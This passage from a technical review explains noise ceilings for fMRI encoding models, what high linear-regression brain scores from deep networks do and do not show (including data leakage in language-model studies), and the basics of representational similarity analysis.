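where $\mu_i$ is the response that the image reliably evokes and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma_n^2$. Let $\sigma_s^2$ be the variance of $\mu_i$ across images. Researchers usually average the $n$ presentations of each image, which shrinks the noise variance to $\sigma_n^2/n$. The averaged responses then have a total variance of $\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_n^2/n$. The best possible prediction for image $i$ is $\mu_i$ itself, and its only error is the remaining noise, so

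$$R^2_{\max} = 1 - \frac{\sigma_n^2/n}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_n^2/n} = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + 1/n}, \qquad s = \frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_n}$$

The ratio $s$ is the noise-ceiling signal-to-noise ratio. The Natural Scenes Dataset includes a value of $s$ for every voxel, and *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex* describes the calculation. The responses are first scaled so that each voxel's total variance is 1. The estimate of the noise variance $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the three responses to each image, averaged over all images. The signal variance is $1 - \sigma_n^2$, or zero if that is negative. Three responses are far too few to measure the noise for any one image, but averaging over thousands of images gives a stable estimate.

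| $s$ | Ceiling, 1 repeat | Ceiling, 3 repeats | Ceiling, 10 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 6% | 17% | 40% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 43% | 71% |
| 1.00 | 50% | 75% | 91% |

The top row is typical of real data. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, the median $s$ in visual cortex, averaged over four participants, is 0.26. A perfect encoder would therefore explain at most about 17% of the variance in three-repeat averages for half of those voxels.

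For a voxel with $s = 0.5$ and three repeats, the ceiling is 0.43, so an encoder with a held-out $R^2$ of 0.30 has a normalised score of 0.30/0.43, or 0.70. If the researcher had estimated the ceiling at 0.35, which corresponds to an $s$ of 0.42, the score would be 0.86, and the apparent gap between the encoder and a perfect one would shrink from 30% to 14%. An estimate of 0.28 would give a score of 1.07, which is impossible because an encoder can't explain more than all of the explainable variance.

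The derivation treats everything that changes between presentations of the same picture as noise, including attention, fatigue, and the memory of having seen it before. Participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset were doing a memory task, so some of this variation is probably orderly brain activity that a model with more inputs could predict.

### Estimating it from repeats

The split-half method needs no explicit estimate of the noise. Researchers divide the presentations of each image into two halves, average within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages across images. Each half contains only half the data and so more noise than the full average, which the Spearman–Brown formula corrects:

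$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1 + r_{\text{half}}}$$

For a voxel with $s = 0.5$ and four presentations, the halves correlate at 1/3 on average. The corrected value is 0.5, matching the formula for $s$ with $n = 4$. This value is a ceiling on $R^2$, even though it is computed from a correlation. The ceiling on $r$ is its square root, 0.71. An encoder's prediction contains no measurement noise, so it can correlate with a noisy response better than a second noisy response can.

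With 20 presentations, there are 92,378 ways to split the data in half, and each gives a slightly different estimate of the ceiling. In *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models*, Schoppe, Harper and colleagues (2016) showed how to compute the same ceiling directly from the signal variance, without splitting the data. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues derived the equivalent for fMRI. Their formula matched an older method that repeatedly simulates noisy responses, and took 0.00007 seconds per voxel instead of 0.06.

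The methods differ more when noise is correlated over time. fMRI noise drifts slowly, so measurements close together in time share some of it. In simulations by Lage-Castellanos and colleagues, estimates that assumed independent noise were too high because they understated the uncertainty in the responses. Comparing responses across separate scanning runs avoided this error, as did the split-half method, though its estimates varied most across simulations. When the researchers scanned ten people who heard 168 sounds six times each, split-half ceilings were slightly higher than run-to-run ceilings in all ten. They suggest using the lower ceiling when the two disagree. Benjamini and Yu, in *The shuffle estimator for explainable variance in fMRI experiments*, likewise warn that correlated noise can inflate estimates of explainable variance, which makes the best possible predictive accuracy seem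 higher than any model could reach.

It's also possible to correct the score itself and never compute a ceiling. Pospisil and Bair (2021), in *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, did this for single neurons. Let $x_i$ be the predictions and $y_i$ the averaged responses to $m$ stimuli, both with means subtracted, and let $\hat\sigma^2$ be the estimated noise variance. Their estimator is

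$$\hat r^2 = \frac{\left(\sum_i x_i y_i\right)^2 - \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{n}\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i x_i^2 \sum_i y_i^2 - (m-1)\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{n}\sum_i x_i^2}$$

Without the subtracted terms, this is the ordinary squared correlation. Noise lowers the score by adding to the measured variance in the denominator. It also adds a little to the numerator, because any prediction correlates slightly with noise by chance. The estimator removes both contributions. In a simulation with 362 stimuli, four repeats and a signal variance half the noise variance, a perfect model averaged a squared correlation of 0.67. The corrected average was 1.00, with 90% of estimates between 0.93 and 1.07.

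Pospisil and Bair then compared ten estimators on the same simulated data. Six gave similar answers, including the one from Schoppe and colleagues. One method used in published work, which normalises by the corrected split-half correlation, gave an average of 1.04 when the true value was 0.5. It seems to have used the split-half value as a ceiling on $r$ rather than on $R^2$. The ceiling on $R^2$ in that simulation was 0.5 and the raw squared correlation averaged 0.25. Dividing 0.25 by 0.5 gives the true value, but dividing it by the square of 0.5 gives 1, which is close to the method's average.

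Even a good estimator can be useless when the recording is noisy. For some neurons, Pospisil and Bair's confidence intervals ran from 0 to 1, so one could not tell a perfect model from a worthless one from those data. In some recent datasets, up to about 40% of neurons failed even a lenient test of signal quality. These results come from neurons, but a voxel with a low $s$ and a small test set has the same problem.

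### Using other people as repeats

In many experiments each person watches a film or listens to a story only once, so researchers often estimate the ceiling from other participants instead of from repeats. They can correlate one person's responses with the average of everyone else's, as *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) did for people listening to stories. Or they can fit a linear model that predicts one person's voxel from other people's voxels, repeat this with larger groups, and extrapolate the accuracy to an infinite number of people.

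Both methods require that people respond alike, at least after a linear mapping. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) describe each voxel's reliable response as a mixture of signals that the stimulus evokes. If the proportions differ from person to person, the correlation with the group average stays below the true ceiling however many people take part. Prediction from other people could reach the true ceiling in principle, but each new person adds hundreds of predictors, and with a recording of limited length the fitted model predicts new data poorly. In the simulations, this method's estimate levelled off far below the true ceiling, so extrapolating the curve did not help.

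Differences of this kind can also arise between repeats in one person. The electrodes or the head may shift between sessions, and a familiar picture may evoke a different response from a new one. Repeat-based ceilings for averaged data are then too low, by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. One can't tell from the data alone how much of the variation between repeats is of this kind. Maier and colleagues note that the true ceiling could lie anywhere between the estimate and 1. When only a lower bound is available, they recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the score divided by the bound, capped at 1. If 0.35 were a lower bound for the voxel above, its score would be reported as 0.30 to 0.86.

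### Scores above the ceiling

Some encoders score above the ceiling, in many cases by chance. The formula gives the expected score of a perfect model, but the noise in a particular test set may happen to line up with the predictions, and the ceiling is itself an estimate with error. About half of Pospisil and Bair's estimates for a perfect model were above 1. They argue against lowering these values to 1 before averaging, because that would pull a perfect model's average below 1.

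If scores exceed the ceiling in many voxels, the ceiling is probably too low. Maier and colleagues think this may be why encoders so often beat ceilings based on prediction from other people. A researcher can also make the ceiling too low by counting signal as noise. Gifford and colleagues combined responses from two tasks to estimate $s$ for their synthetic images, and they point out that this counts real differences between the tasks as noise.

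A model can also legitimately exceed a ceiling if it receives information about the particular viewing that the ceiling treats as noise. *Neural network-based encoding in free-viewing fMRI with gaze-aware models* (2026) uses each participant's gaze position and reports no ceiling. The dataset has no repeats, and a ceiling measured while people held their gaze still would not have applied. A ceiling based on agreement between people would have distorted comparisons between regions, because people look at different things and this affects the early visual areas more than others.

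Even a model with the right features can stay below the ceiling, because the ceiling's definition assumes unlimited training data and real encoders have far less. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues simulated responses from 128 features, then fitted a ridge model on those same features with 126 training stimuli. The model did not reach the ceiling at any penalty. A gap below the ceiling may therefore mean that the features are wrong, or only that the experiment was too short to estimate the weights accurately.

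### Common mistakes with normalised scores

Confusing $r$ with $R^2$ is probably the most common mistake. For the voxel with an $R^2$ ceiling of 0.43, an $R^2$ of 0.30 corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.55, if the predictions have the right scale. Dividing 0.55 by 0.43 gives a meaningless 1.28. The correct divisor is the ceiling on $r$, 0.65, which gives 0.84, or 0.70 when squared. Adeli, Minni and Kriegeskorte (2025) avoid this mistake in *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* by squaring the correlation before dividing.

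*TRIBE* (2025) presents an encoder for responses to films and estimates the noise ceiling from two films that each participant watched twice. It reports a normalised correlation of 0.54 and describes this as 54% of the explainable variance. The division by the ceiling is correct, but the share of variance is the square of the correlation, about 29%. That is still a respectable score for whole-brain responses to films, though about 70% of the explainable variance remains unexplained.

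The ceiling must also match the number of repeats averaged in the test data. If a researcher scores an encoder on three-repeat averages and divides by the single-presentation ceiling of 0.20, the voxel's score becomes 1.5.

A few voxels with tiny ceilings can dominate an average of normalised scores. Suppose a second voxel has an $R^2$ of 0.03 and an estimated ceiling of 0.02. Its normalised score is 1.5, and the average of the two voxels' scores is 1.10. Dividing the sum of the two $R^2$ values by the sum of the two ceilings gives 0.73, because the noisy voxel then carries little weight.

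Large negative scores cause similar trouble. Schoppe and colleagues scored predictions for 77 neurons in ferret auditory cortex using a normalised form of explained variance that has no lower limit. The average score was 15%, but it rose to over 19% when they set the negative scores to zero. Some neurons with negative scores had predictions whose squared, normalised correlation with the responses was 0.2 to 0.3. The negative scores came partly from predictions that varied too much in size, which can be fixed by multiplying by a constant.

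Lage-Castellanos and colleagues recommend reporting the raw score and the ceiling side by side, and give another reason to do so. A correlation of 0.1 with a ceiling of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.4 with a ceiling of 0.8 both normalise to 0.5, but the second is much stronger evidence that the model predicts anything.

Selecting voxels by reliability excludes those with very low noise ceilings, but it also changes what the score measures. For most of their analyses, Gifford and colleagues kept only locations with $s$ above 0.6, well above the median of 0.26 in the Natural Scenes Dataset, although they fitted their encoders at every location. Adeli and colleagues modelled about 15,000 of the most visually responsive locations in each hemisphere. An average over such a selection measures how well a model predicts the voxels with the clearest signal, and is weak evidence about the voxels left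 out.

Selection can also bias the ceilings. Some voxels pass a threshold only because chance made their estimated $s$ too high. If the researcher uses the same estimates as ceilings, those voxels' normalised scores will be too low. Choosing voxels because the encoder predicts them well makes the scores too high if the researcher uses the same test data to choose the voxels and to score them.

With few repeats and a small test set, the estimated noise ceilings of weak voxels are too high. For a voxel with no signal, subtracting the noise variance from the total variance should give about zero, with small errors in either direction. Researchers set the negative values to zero and keep the positive ones, so the average is above zero. In simulations by Maier and colleagues, the two usual repeat-based estimators overestimated the ceiling when the true ceiling was low and there were few repeats.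 More repeats raised the true ceiling and removed the bias.

A ceiling also applies only to the set of images used to estimate it, because the signal variance depends on how much the images differ. Suppose the voxel with $s = 0.5$ for varied photographs responds much more similarly to different faces, so that $s = 0.2$ for a set of only faces. The three-repeat ceiling falls from 43% to 11%. An encoder with an $R^2$ of 0.08 on the faces explains 75% of the variance that any model could, but dividing by the ceiling for varied photographs would give 19%. Testing an encoder on a new kind of stimulus therefore requires repeats of the new stimuli. Gifford and colleagues estimated $s$ separately for their synthetic images and the original photographs for this reason.

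A voxel's ceiling also depends on which trials are used to estimate it. *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience* uses only images for which the participant pressed a button on all three presentations, since a missing response may mean the participant was inattentive. This left between 3,247 and 4,179 images per person. The resulting ceiling is a fair standard for responses from attentive viewing, but it is probably too high for a test set that includes the other trials.

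### What a ceiling cannot show

An encoder that reaches the ceiling has captured all the variance that the images can predict, for images like those in the test set. It may still rely on the wrong features, as the ridge model in the previous section did when it gave weight to tableware for a voxel that responds only to food. Scanner noise would lower that model's raw score and the ceiling together, so its normalised squared correlation would still be about 0.97.

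Different kinds of encoder can also approach the same ceiling. In *Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2025) fitted two networks to the Natural Scenes Dataset using the same image features. The networks differed only in that one had a nonlinear step between its layers. Both came close to the ceiling in many voxels, and their scores had a correlation across voxels of at least 0.82 in every region. If two mappings both predict nearly everything predictable about responses to the test images, comparing their scores cannot show which is closer to what the region does.

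The meaning of a ceiling also depends on how it was estimated. A repeat-based ceiling measures how much of one person's response the stimulus determines, including whatever is peculiar to that person, while a ceiling from other people measures how much of the response other brains can predict. An encoder fitted to one person can legitimately exceed the second ceiling by learning that person's peculiarities. To judge whether a model is brain-like, Maier and colleagues recommend counting only the signals that most people share, which lowers the ceiling. The repeat-based ceiling is the relevant one for an encoder that stands in for a region in a particular person.

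Chen and Bonner (2024), in *How to estimate noise ceilings for computational models of visual cortex*, propose that noise ceilings also account for variation between the networks that supply the features. Two networks with the same design and training data learn somewhat different features if they start from different random weights. Chen and Bonner combine the consistency of features across such networks with the reliability of trials and participants into one ceiling, and found that inconsistency between networks strongly limits it. This ceiling is useful for judging a type of network but not a single fitted encoder, because that encoder's features are fixed and it could predict the voxel better than encoders built on other networks of the same type.

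## What does a high score from a linear mapping show?

Researchers who find that a layer of a deep network predicts a brain region well often conclude that the layer and the region represent similar things. They reason that a weighted sum does little computing, so whatever the encoder predicts must already be present in the features. *Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations?*, a LessWrong forum post, gathers such findings and notes that some people treat them as evidence that networks and brains converge on the same representations and even the same algorithms.

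Beating chance is weak evidence, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas warned. *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses* found that practically every face-coding model tested predicted held-out data significantly better than zero. Even a score near the noise ceiling can come from the wrong features, as in the food and tableware example, or from something in the data that has little to do with what the region does.

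### Prediction without a shared code

A linear mapping can predict voxel patterns better than chance even when no voxel holds any of the model's features. In a toy example, the stimuli are the whole numbers from 0 to 99,999, and the features are their five decimal digits. The "region" has 17 voxels that hold the same number in binary, each either on or off. A linear regression from digits to voxels, fitted on 90% of the numbers, predicts the voxel patterns for the rest, and all the test patterns are ranked by how close they are to each prediction. In a simulation of this kind, the right pattern ranked ahead of 70% of the others on average, compared with 50% by guessing.

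The linear mapping works because the decimal and binary codes are systematically related. The voxel for 65,536 is on for roughly the largest third of the numbers, so a weighted sum of the decimal digits predicts it with a correlation of about 0.82, almost entirely through the first digit. The voxel for 1 is on when the number is odd. The last decimal digit determines this completely, but a weighted sum can hardly use that information, so the correlation is only 0.17.

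The example shows that successful prediction doesn't require a shared format. But it contains no noise, so the right features would score perfectly, and a researcher who saw 70% would look for better ones. Finding out whether features of a different kind can also come close to the best available score requires real networks and real data.

### Very different networks score alike

Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, compared 224 vision models on a large fMRI dataset. They chose the models so that they could compare ones that differed in only one property, such as the training images. Training images had the largest and most consistent effect on how well the models predicted brain responses. Otherwise, many models predicted the responses about equally well even though their internal representations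 clearly differed. Conwell and colleagues suspect that the standard methods of linking models to brains are too flexible.

Differences between networks' scores are also small for monkey recordings. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) scored 15 convolutional and transformer networks on a public benchmark. The standard deviation of the scores across networks was 0.021 in V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in inferior temporal cortex (IT), the monkey's high-level object area. Scores varied more in V1, where the best networks had known properties of V1 neurons built into their design.

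Similar scores could mean that the networks have learned the same thing, or that the score doesn't detect their differences. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, provide some support for the first explanation. They found that networks with different designs, tasks and training data share a small set of dimensions, and that reducing each network to fewer than 10 of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its representational similarity to the human brain. They measured similarity without a fitted mapping, so the result doesn't carry over directly to regression scores. If it does hold for them, a high score is evidence about what nearly every network learns from photographs, and only weak evidence for the particular network a researcher used.

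### What raises a regression score

One property that may raise scores is the number of dimensions along which a layer's responses vary. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, measured this with the effective dimensionality,

$$\mathrm{ED} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the layer's responses along its $i$-th principal component. Three components with equal variance give an ED of 3. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 1.5, because most of the variation lies along one line.

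They used responses to 10,000 photographs to calculate the ED of 568 layers, mostly from one family of convolutional networks. They then fitted linear encoders from each layer to 168 recording sites in monkey IT, using 3,200 images. Layers with a higher ED better predicted the responses to held-out images, and they also better predicted human fMRI responses. The trend remained after they controlled for the layer's depth and the network's size.

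Elmoznino and Bonner suggest that layers with high effective dimensionality (ED) may predict voxels better because they offer more dimensions to combine. If a layer has hundreds of dimensions, there is a good chance that some weighted sum of them will match a voxel, even if the layer resembles the brain only moderately, whereas a layer with one dimension needs exactly the right one. This isn't overfitting, because the scores come from new images. They regard high dimensionality as a real advantage, and the high-ED layers were also better at learning new categories. But if high dimensionality raises the score of any layer that has it, a researcher can't read the score as a measure of resemblance alone.

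The spectral theory of regression separates the two influences. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, divide the variation in brain responses into patterns across the stimuli, one for each principal direction of the layer's activity. After fitting on $p$ stimuli, the expected error, as a share of the total response, is

$$E_g(p) = \sum_i W_i \, \frac{\kappa^2}{1-\gamma} \, \frac{1}{(p\lambda_i + \kappa)^2}$$

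Here $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the layer varies along pattern $i$, and $W_i$ is the share of the brain response that lies along it. $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ are the same for every pattern and depend on the penalty, the number of stimuli and the $\lambda$ values. Ignoring the common factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, a pattern with $p\lambda_i = 9\kappa$ keeps 1% of its initial error, and a pattern with $p\lambda_i = \kappa/10$ keeps 83%. So a layer can predict well because its variance is spread so that many patterns are learnable, or because the brain's responses lie along the patterns where the layer varies most. Only the second is the alignment that the standard inference needs.

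Canatar and colleagues applied this to 516 layers of 32 networks and recordings from four monkey visual areas. The predicted errors matched the actual ones with an $R^2$ of 0.97 in V4 and IT and 0.9 in V1 and V2. The researchers then combined the $\lambda$ values of a trained network with the $W$ values of an untrained one, and the reverse. For IT, the trained network's $W$ values gave the lower error with either set of $\lambda$ values. So training brought the network closer to IT in a way that the spread of its variance can't explain.

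Canatar and colleagues also found that effective dimensionality (ED) was not well correlated with error in their data. This conflicts with Elmoznino and Bonner's result, perhaps partly because the two groups measured ED differently. Elmoznino and Bonner averaged each feature map over the image before calculating ED, and found a weaker relation without that step. Canatar and colleagues did not average. They also included transformers, and Elmoznino and Bonner warn against comparing ED between dissimilar architectures. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) cites a simple recurrent network that has low dimensionality but is still a good predictor of the rodent entorhinal cortex, an area involved in navigation. Dimensionality can therefore raise scores in some comparisons, but it isn't a general explanation of them.

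The theory also shows that encoders with the same score can make different errors. An error of 0.4 could be spread across 100 patterns that contribute 0.004 each, or concentrated in four that contribute 0.1 each. Canatar and colleagues found layers with similar scores but different distributions of error, though with less variety than they had expected.

*Representation Biases* describes how networks tend to give some features, such as simple ones, much more variance than others they also compute. Since ridge regression favours high-variance features, an encoder may give little weight to lower-variance ones that matter as much to the network's behaviour.

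Schaeffer and colleagues, in *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, draw the most pessimistic conclusion from work of this kind. They argue that neuroscientists never agreed on what makes a model of the brain good, so they adopted predictive accuracy as a stand-in and then overfitted to it. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In one neural circuit they cite, the models that predicted best did not match the circuit's key properties. They also say that linear comparisons mostly reveal the built-in biases of linear regression. The warning about choosing models by score seems right, but the claim about linear regression goes too far for visual cortex, given Canatar and colleagues' evidence that training improves alignment itself. *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach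 Us About The Brain?*, another version of the paper, more modestly calls for a wider range of methods.

### When the right answer is known

Nobody knows the true model of a brain region, so it is hard to check whether the best-scoring network is the right one. Han and colleagues made the check possible by replacing the brain with a network. They used six architectures in turn as the target: three convolutional networks, a recurrent network called CORnet-S, a transformer, and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. They sampled 3,000 units from each target layer, recorded the units' responses to 3,200 images of objects, and fitted ridge regressions to predict these responses from every layer of every candidate network. One candidate always had the same architecture as the target, usually with different random starting weights.

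These conditions were much easier than those of any real experiment, because there was no noise and the candidates always included the correct architecture. The correct architecture scored best for most target layers, but for several layers of three targets, a wrong one had a higher median score. Someone who recorded from ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, would sometimes have concluded that it was closest to the recurrent CORnet-S. In many other layers, the correct network's lead was not statistically significant.

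Neuroscientists often ask a broader question, such as whether the brain uses something like attention. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers, excluding the target's exact architecture. The two families' scores overlapped heavily, and regression showed no significant difference between them in ten target layers across three targets. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, also predicted monkey recordings at least as well as it predicted a second AlexNet, so its score could hardly be higher if the monkey's visual cortex were an AlexNet.

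Photographs and realistic objects separated the candidates better than textures and noise did, even for early layers. The texture set had only 135 images, while the others had 3,000 or more, so its size may explain some of the difference.

Avitan and Golan ran a similar test with realistic noise in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025), using human judgments instead of brain responses as the target. They fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million choices of the odd one out among three objects. They then generated artificial choices from each fitted model and tested whether that model would fit them best. Even with millions of training examples, it did so less than 80% of the time. Avitan and Golan attribute the errors partly to the linear fit, which changes the geometry of each model's representation. Flexible fitting made all the models more accurate but harder to tell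 apart.

### Leakage and simple features in language data

A high score may also reflect how a researcher divided the data. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models on three datasets: fMRI from people reading short passages, fMRI from people listening to stories, and recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface as people read sentences. GPT2-XL, which was trained to predict the next word, did best and accounted for 100% of the explainable variance in one dataset. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better. They took this as evidence that the brain works by prediction.

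Their training and test sets were shuffled, so some sentences of a passage went into training and others into testing. Brain responses a few seconds apart resemble each other partly for reasons unrelated to the words. If the second and fourth sentences of a passage are in the training set and the third is in the test set, an encoder can predict the response to the third fairly well even if its features show only that the three belong together.

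Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* by building a feature space with no language in it. It gives each sentence its own axis, then smooths the features within each passage, so that neighbouring sentences have similar features and sentences from different passages share none. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to more models. With shuffled data, the language-free features did as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three datasets. They explained over 80% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the passage data, over 50% in the electrode data and nearly all of it in the stories.

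When Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages instead, those features necessarily scored zero, and GPT2-XL's score fell. In the passage data, the ranking of its layers largely reversed, with correlations between the old and new rankings of −0.60 to −0.86, depending on how they summarised each sentence. The link with next-word prediction also disappeared among models that use context.

Some of what remained came from very simple features. Feghhi and colleagues used banded ridge regression to compare GPT2-XL with a sentence's position in its passage and its length, five numbers in all, and then added static word vectors, which represent a word the same way in every context. These are the average $R^2$ values for the two passage experiments:

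| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.032 | 0.037 |
| Position and length | 0.013 | 0.031 |
| Position, length and static word vectors | 0.025 | 0.040 |

Sentence position and length also explained 98% of what an untrained GPT2-XL could predict in one experiment and 100% in the other. Feghhi and colleagues found a simpler explanation for the untrained network's good scores, which other researchers had seen as a sign that its architecture is brain-like. The first layer of a random network gives each word a slightly positive average value, so adding up the words in a sentence roughly counts them. The network's position codes are also random, but they are the same for every passage, so sentences in the same position get similar features.

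These results undermine the inference from these scores to a shared mechanism of prediction, but they don't show that the language regions ignore language. A sentence's position is correlated with how a passage develops, and Hadidi and colleagues say they cannot tell which of the two the brain responds to. The datasets are also small, with 384 and 243 sentences in the passage experiments, which puts a model with 1,600 features at a disadvantage against one with five. Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, also challenged the timing evidence for such a mechanism. They reanalysed published recordings in which encoders predicted brain activity before a word began, and concluded that this does not show that the brain activates the word in advance. The journal's editors described the paper's evidence as incomplete.

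### Choosing the best layer

Researchers usually report the score of a network's best layer. If they choose that layer using the test data, the score is too high, because the layer came out best partly by chance. Suppose two networks have 10 and 48 layers, all equally good, and each layer's measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best layer's score will be about 0.03 too high on average in the first network and 0.045 in the second, so the deeper network will appear better only because it has more layers to choose from. In real networks, neighbouring layers are similar, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller, but it still favours deep networks.

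*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* avoided this bias for monkey visual cortex by using public data to select each network's best layer and separate data to evaluate it. The bias isn't always large. Hadidi and colleagues followed Schrimpf and colleagues in choosing the best layer on test data, and gave their simple features as many tries as GPT2-XL had layers. They got nearly identical results when they chose on validation data instead.

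Other choices can matter more, such as how to handle the many words that one fMRI response to a sentence covers. Researchers must either combine the network's activity over those words or use only one word. Hadidi and colleagues compared models that read left to right with models that read in both directions, using the passage data with whole passages held out. When they used only the last word, 51% of comparisons favoured the left-to-right models, but fewer than 10% did when they averaged or summed over the words.

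### What better tests can establish

Many studies had already avoided the worst of these problems. In *Open reviews* (2025), Nastase, a neuroscientist who works on language encoders, agreed with the criticism of shuffled data but warned against dismissing the whole field. He listed many studies that held out continuous stretches or entire stories for testing, and some that included word rate and individual speech sounds as competing features. Hadidi and colleagues later reviewed 28 studies on other datasets and found shuffled splits in only one. They add that work with longer stories and larger samples often finds a link between next-word prediction and brain scores. Nastase also suggests harder tests, such as training and testing on entirely different words, or predicting one person's responses with an encoder fitted to another's.

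High scores have held up in careful tests, but it is still unclear what they mean. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that language models predicted brain activity across a wide network of regions in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But neither the models' surprise at each word nor the dimensionality of their layers reproduced the pattern of scores across layers, which counts against explanations based on prediction or compression. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that correlations with the brain were specific to models trained on human language, which an artefact of the regression wouldn't explain. But these correlations also depended on the models having position codes, and position is the feature that Feghhi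 and colleagues worry about.

Changing a network gives stronger evidence than comparing finished networks. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), Merlin and Toneva trained language models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting words well on the same text. The altered models became worse at other language tasks, especially those that test meaning and grammar. So the information that predicts brain activity overlaps with information the models need for those tasks. The brain and the models may still represent it in different forms, as the decimal digits and the binary voxels represented the same numbers.

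Researchers can also choose stimuli on which the candidate models disagree. Han and colleagues propose testing whether the response to one part of an image depends on distant parts, as it would in a network with dense connections but not in one with only local connections. *Only Brains Align with Brains* proposes comparing a model's similarity to each brain region with a real region's similarity to the others. A model of V4 should then resemble V1 and IT about as much as V4 does.

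One argument for the linear score is that a neuron roughly adds up weighted inputs, so anything a linear mapping can extract from a group of neurons is also available to a neuron directly downstream. Some researchers therefore define a representation as information that can be read out linearly. On this view, it matters a great deal that a layer predicts a region through a weighted sum.

The comparison with a downstream neuron is a good defence of linear mappings, but it only partly applies to encoding scores, because the neuron reads from the region while the encoder predicts the region from the network. A high encoding score shows only that a network layer contains the region's signal in an easily readable form, perhaps along with much that the region ignores. Suppose a region responds only to the amount of food in a picture, and a layer has 1,000 independent features, one of which measures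 food. The layer predicts the region perfectly, yet the region carries information about only one of the layer's features. To claim that the two represent the same things, a researcher would also have to predict the layer from the region, which is difficult because fMRI measurements are noisy and coarse.

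## What does representational similarity analysis add, and where does it mislead?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a brain region with a network layer by measuring how much the region's responses differ for each pair of stimuli, doing the same for the layer, and checking whether the two sets of differences agree. It fits no mapping between the two, so a layer can't score well merely because some weighted sum of its features predicts the voxels' responses. However, the result depends heavily on noise, the timing of the scan and the choice of stimuli.

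### From response patterns to distances

Representational similarity analysis starts with a region's response pattern to each stimulus, meaning the responses of all the voxels in the region. The researcher calculates how far apart the patterns are for every pair of stimuli and enters these distances in a square table, the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). A network layer gets its own matrix for the same stimuli, with units in place of voxels. The researcher then correlates the entries of the two matrices. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) provides software for these steps.

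Suppose a region has three voxels. Its response patterns are (4, 1, 0) for a picture of a woman, (3, 2, 0) for a dog, (0, 1, 3) for a house and (1, 0, 2) for a car. A network layer has two units, and its patterns for the same pictures are (4, 4), (3, 6), (0, 0) and (1, 4). The squared Euclidean distance between two patterns is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding values, so the region's patterns for the woman and the dog are 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 apart.

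| Pair | Distance in region (rank) | Distance in layer (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, dog | 2 (1) | 5 (1) |
| House, car | 3 (2) | 17 (4) |
| Dog, car | 12 (3) | 8 (2) |
| Woman, car | 14 (4) | 9 (3) |
| Dog, house | 19 (5) | 45 (6) |
| Woman, house | 25 (6) | 32 (5) |

Nili and colleagues recommend correlating the ranks, because the fMRI signal may not be proportional to the underlying neural differences. The squared rank differences here add up to 8, so Spearman's correlation is $1 - 6 \times 8 / (6 \times 35) = 0.77$. The layer broadly agrees with the region, except that it puts the house and the car too far apart. This comparison doesn't require matching units to voxels, or even having equal numbers of them.

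The results also depend on the choice of distance. The correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two patterns, does not reflect how strong the responses are. If a house evokes the same pattern as a car at twice the strength, the correlation distance between the two patterns is 0 even though their Euclidean distance is not.

### How RSA relates to encoding models

RSA and ridge regression look like quite different methods, but Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, show that they test much the same thing. Let $U$ hold the region's noiseless responses, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each of $P$ voxels. The second moment of the responses is the matrix

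$$G = \frac{1}{P}\, U U^\top$$

Each entry $G_{ij}$ is the product of a voxel's responses to stimuli $i$ and $j$, averaged over voxels. The squared distance between two patterns, divided by the number of voxels, follows directly:

$$d_{ij} = G_{ii} - 2G_{ij} + G_{jj}$$

An encoding model predicts $U = MW$, where $M$ holds the features of each stimulus and $W$ the weights of each voxel. Suppose each voxel's weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance $\sigma_w^2$ for every feature. The model then predicts that $G$ will be $\sigma_w^2 M M^\top$, so the predicted distances between stimuli are proportional to their Euclidean distances in feature space, which are the distances RSA takes from a network layer.

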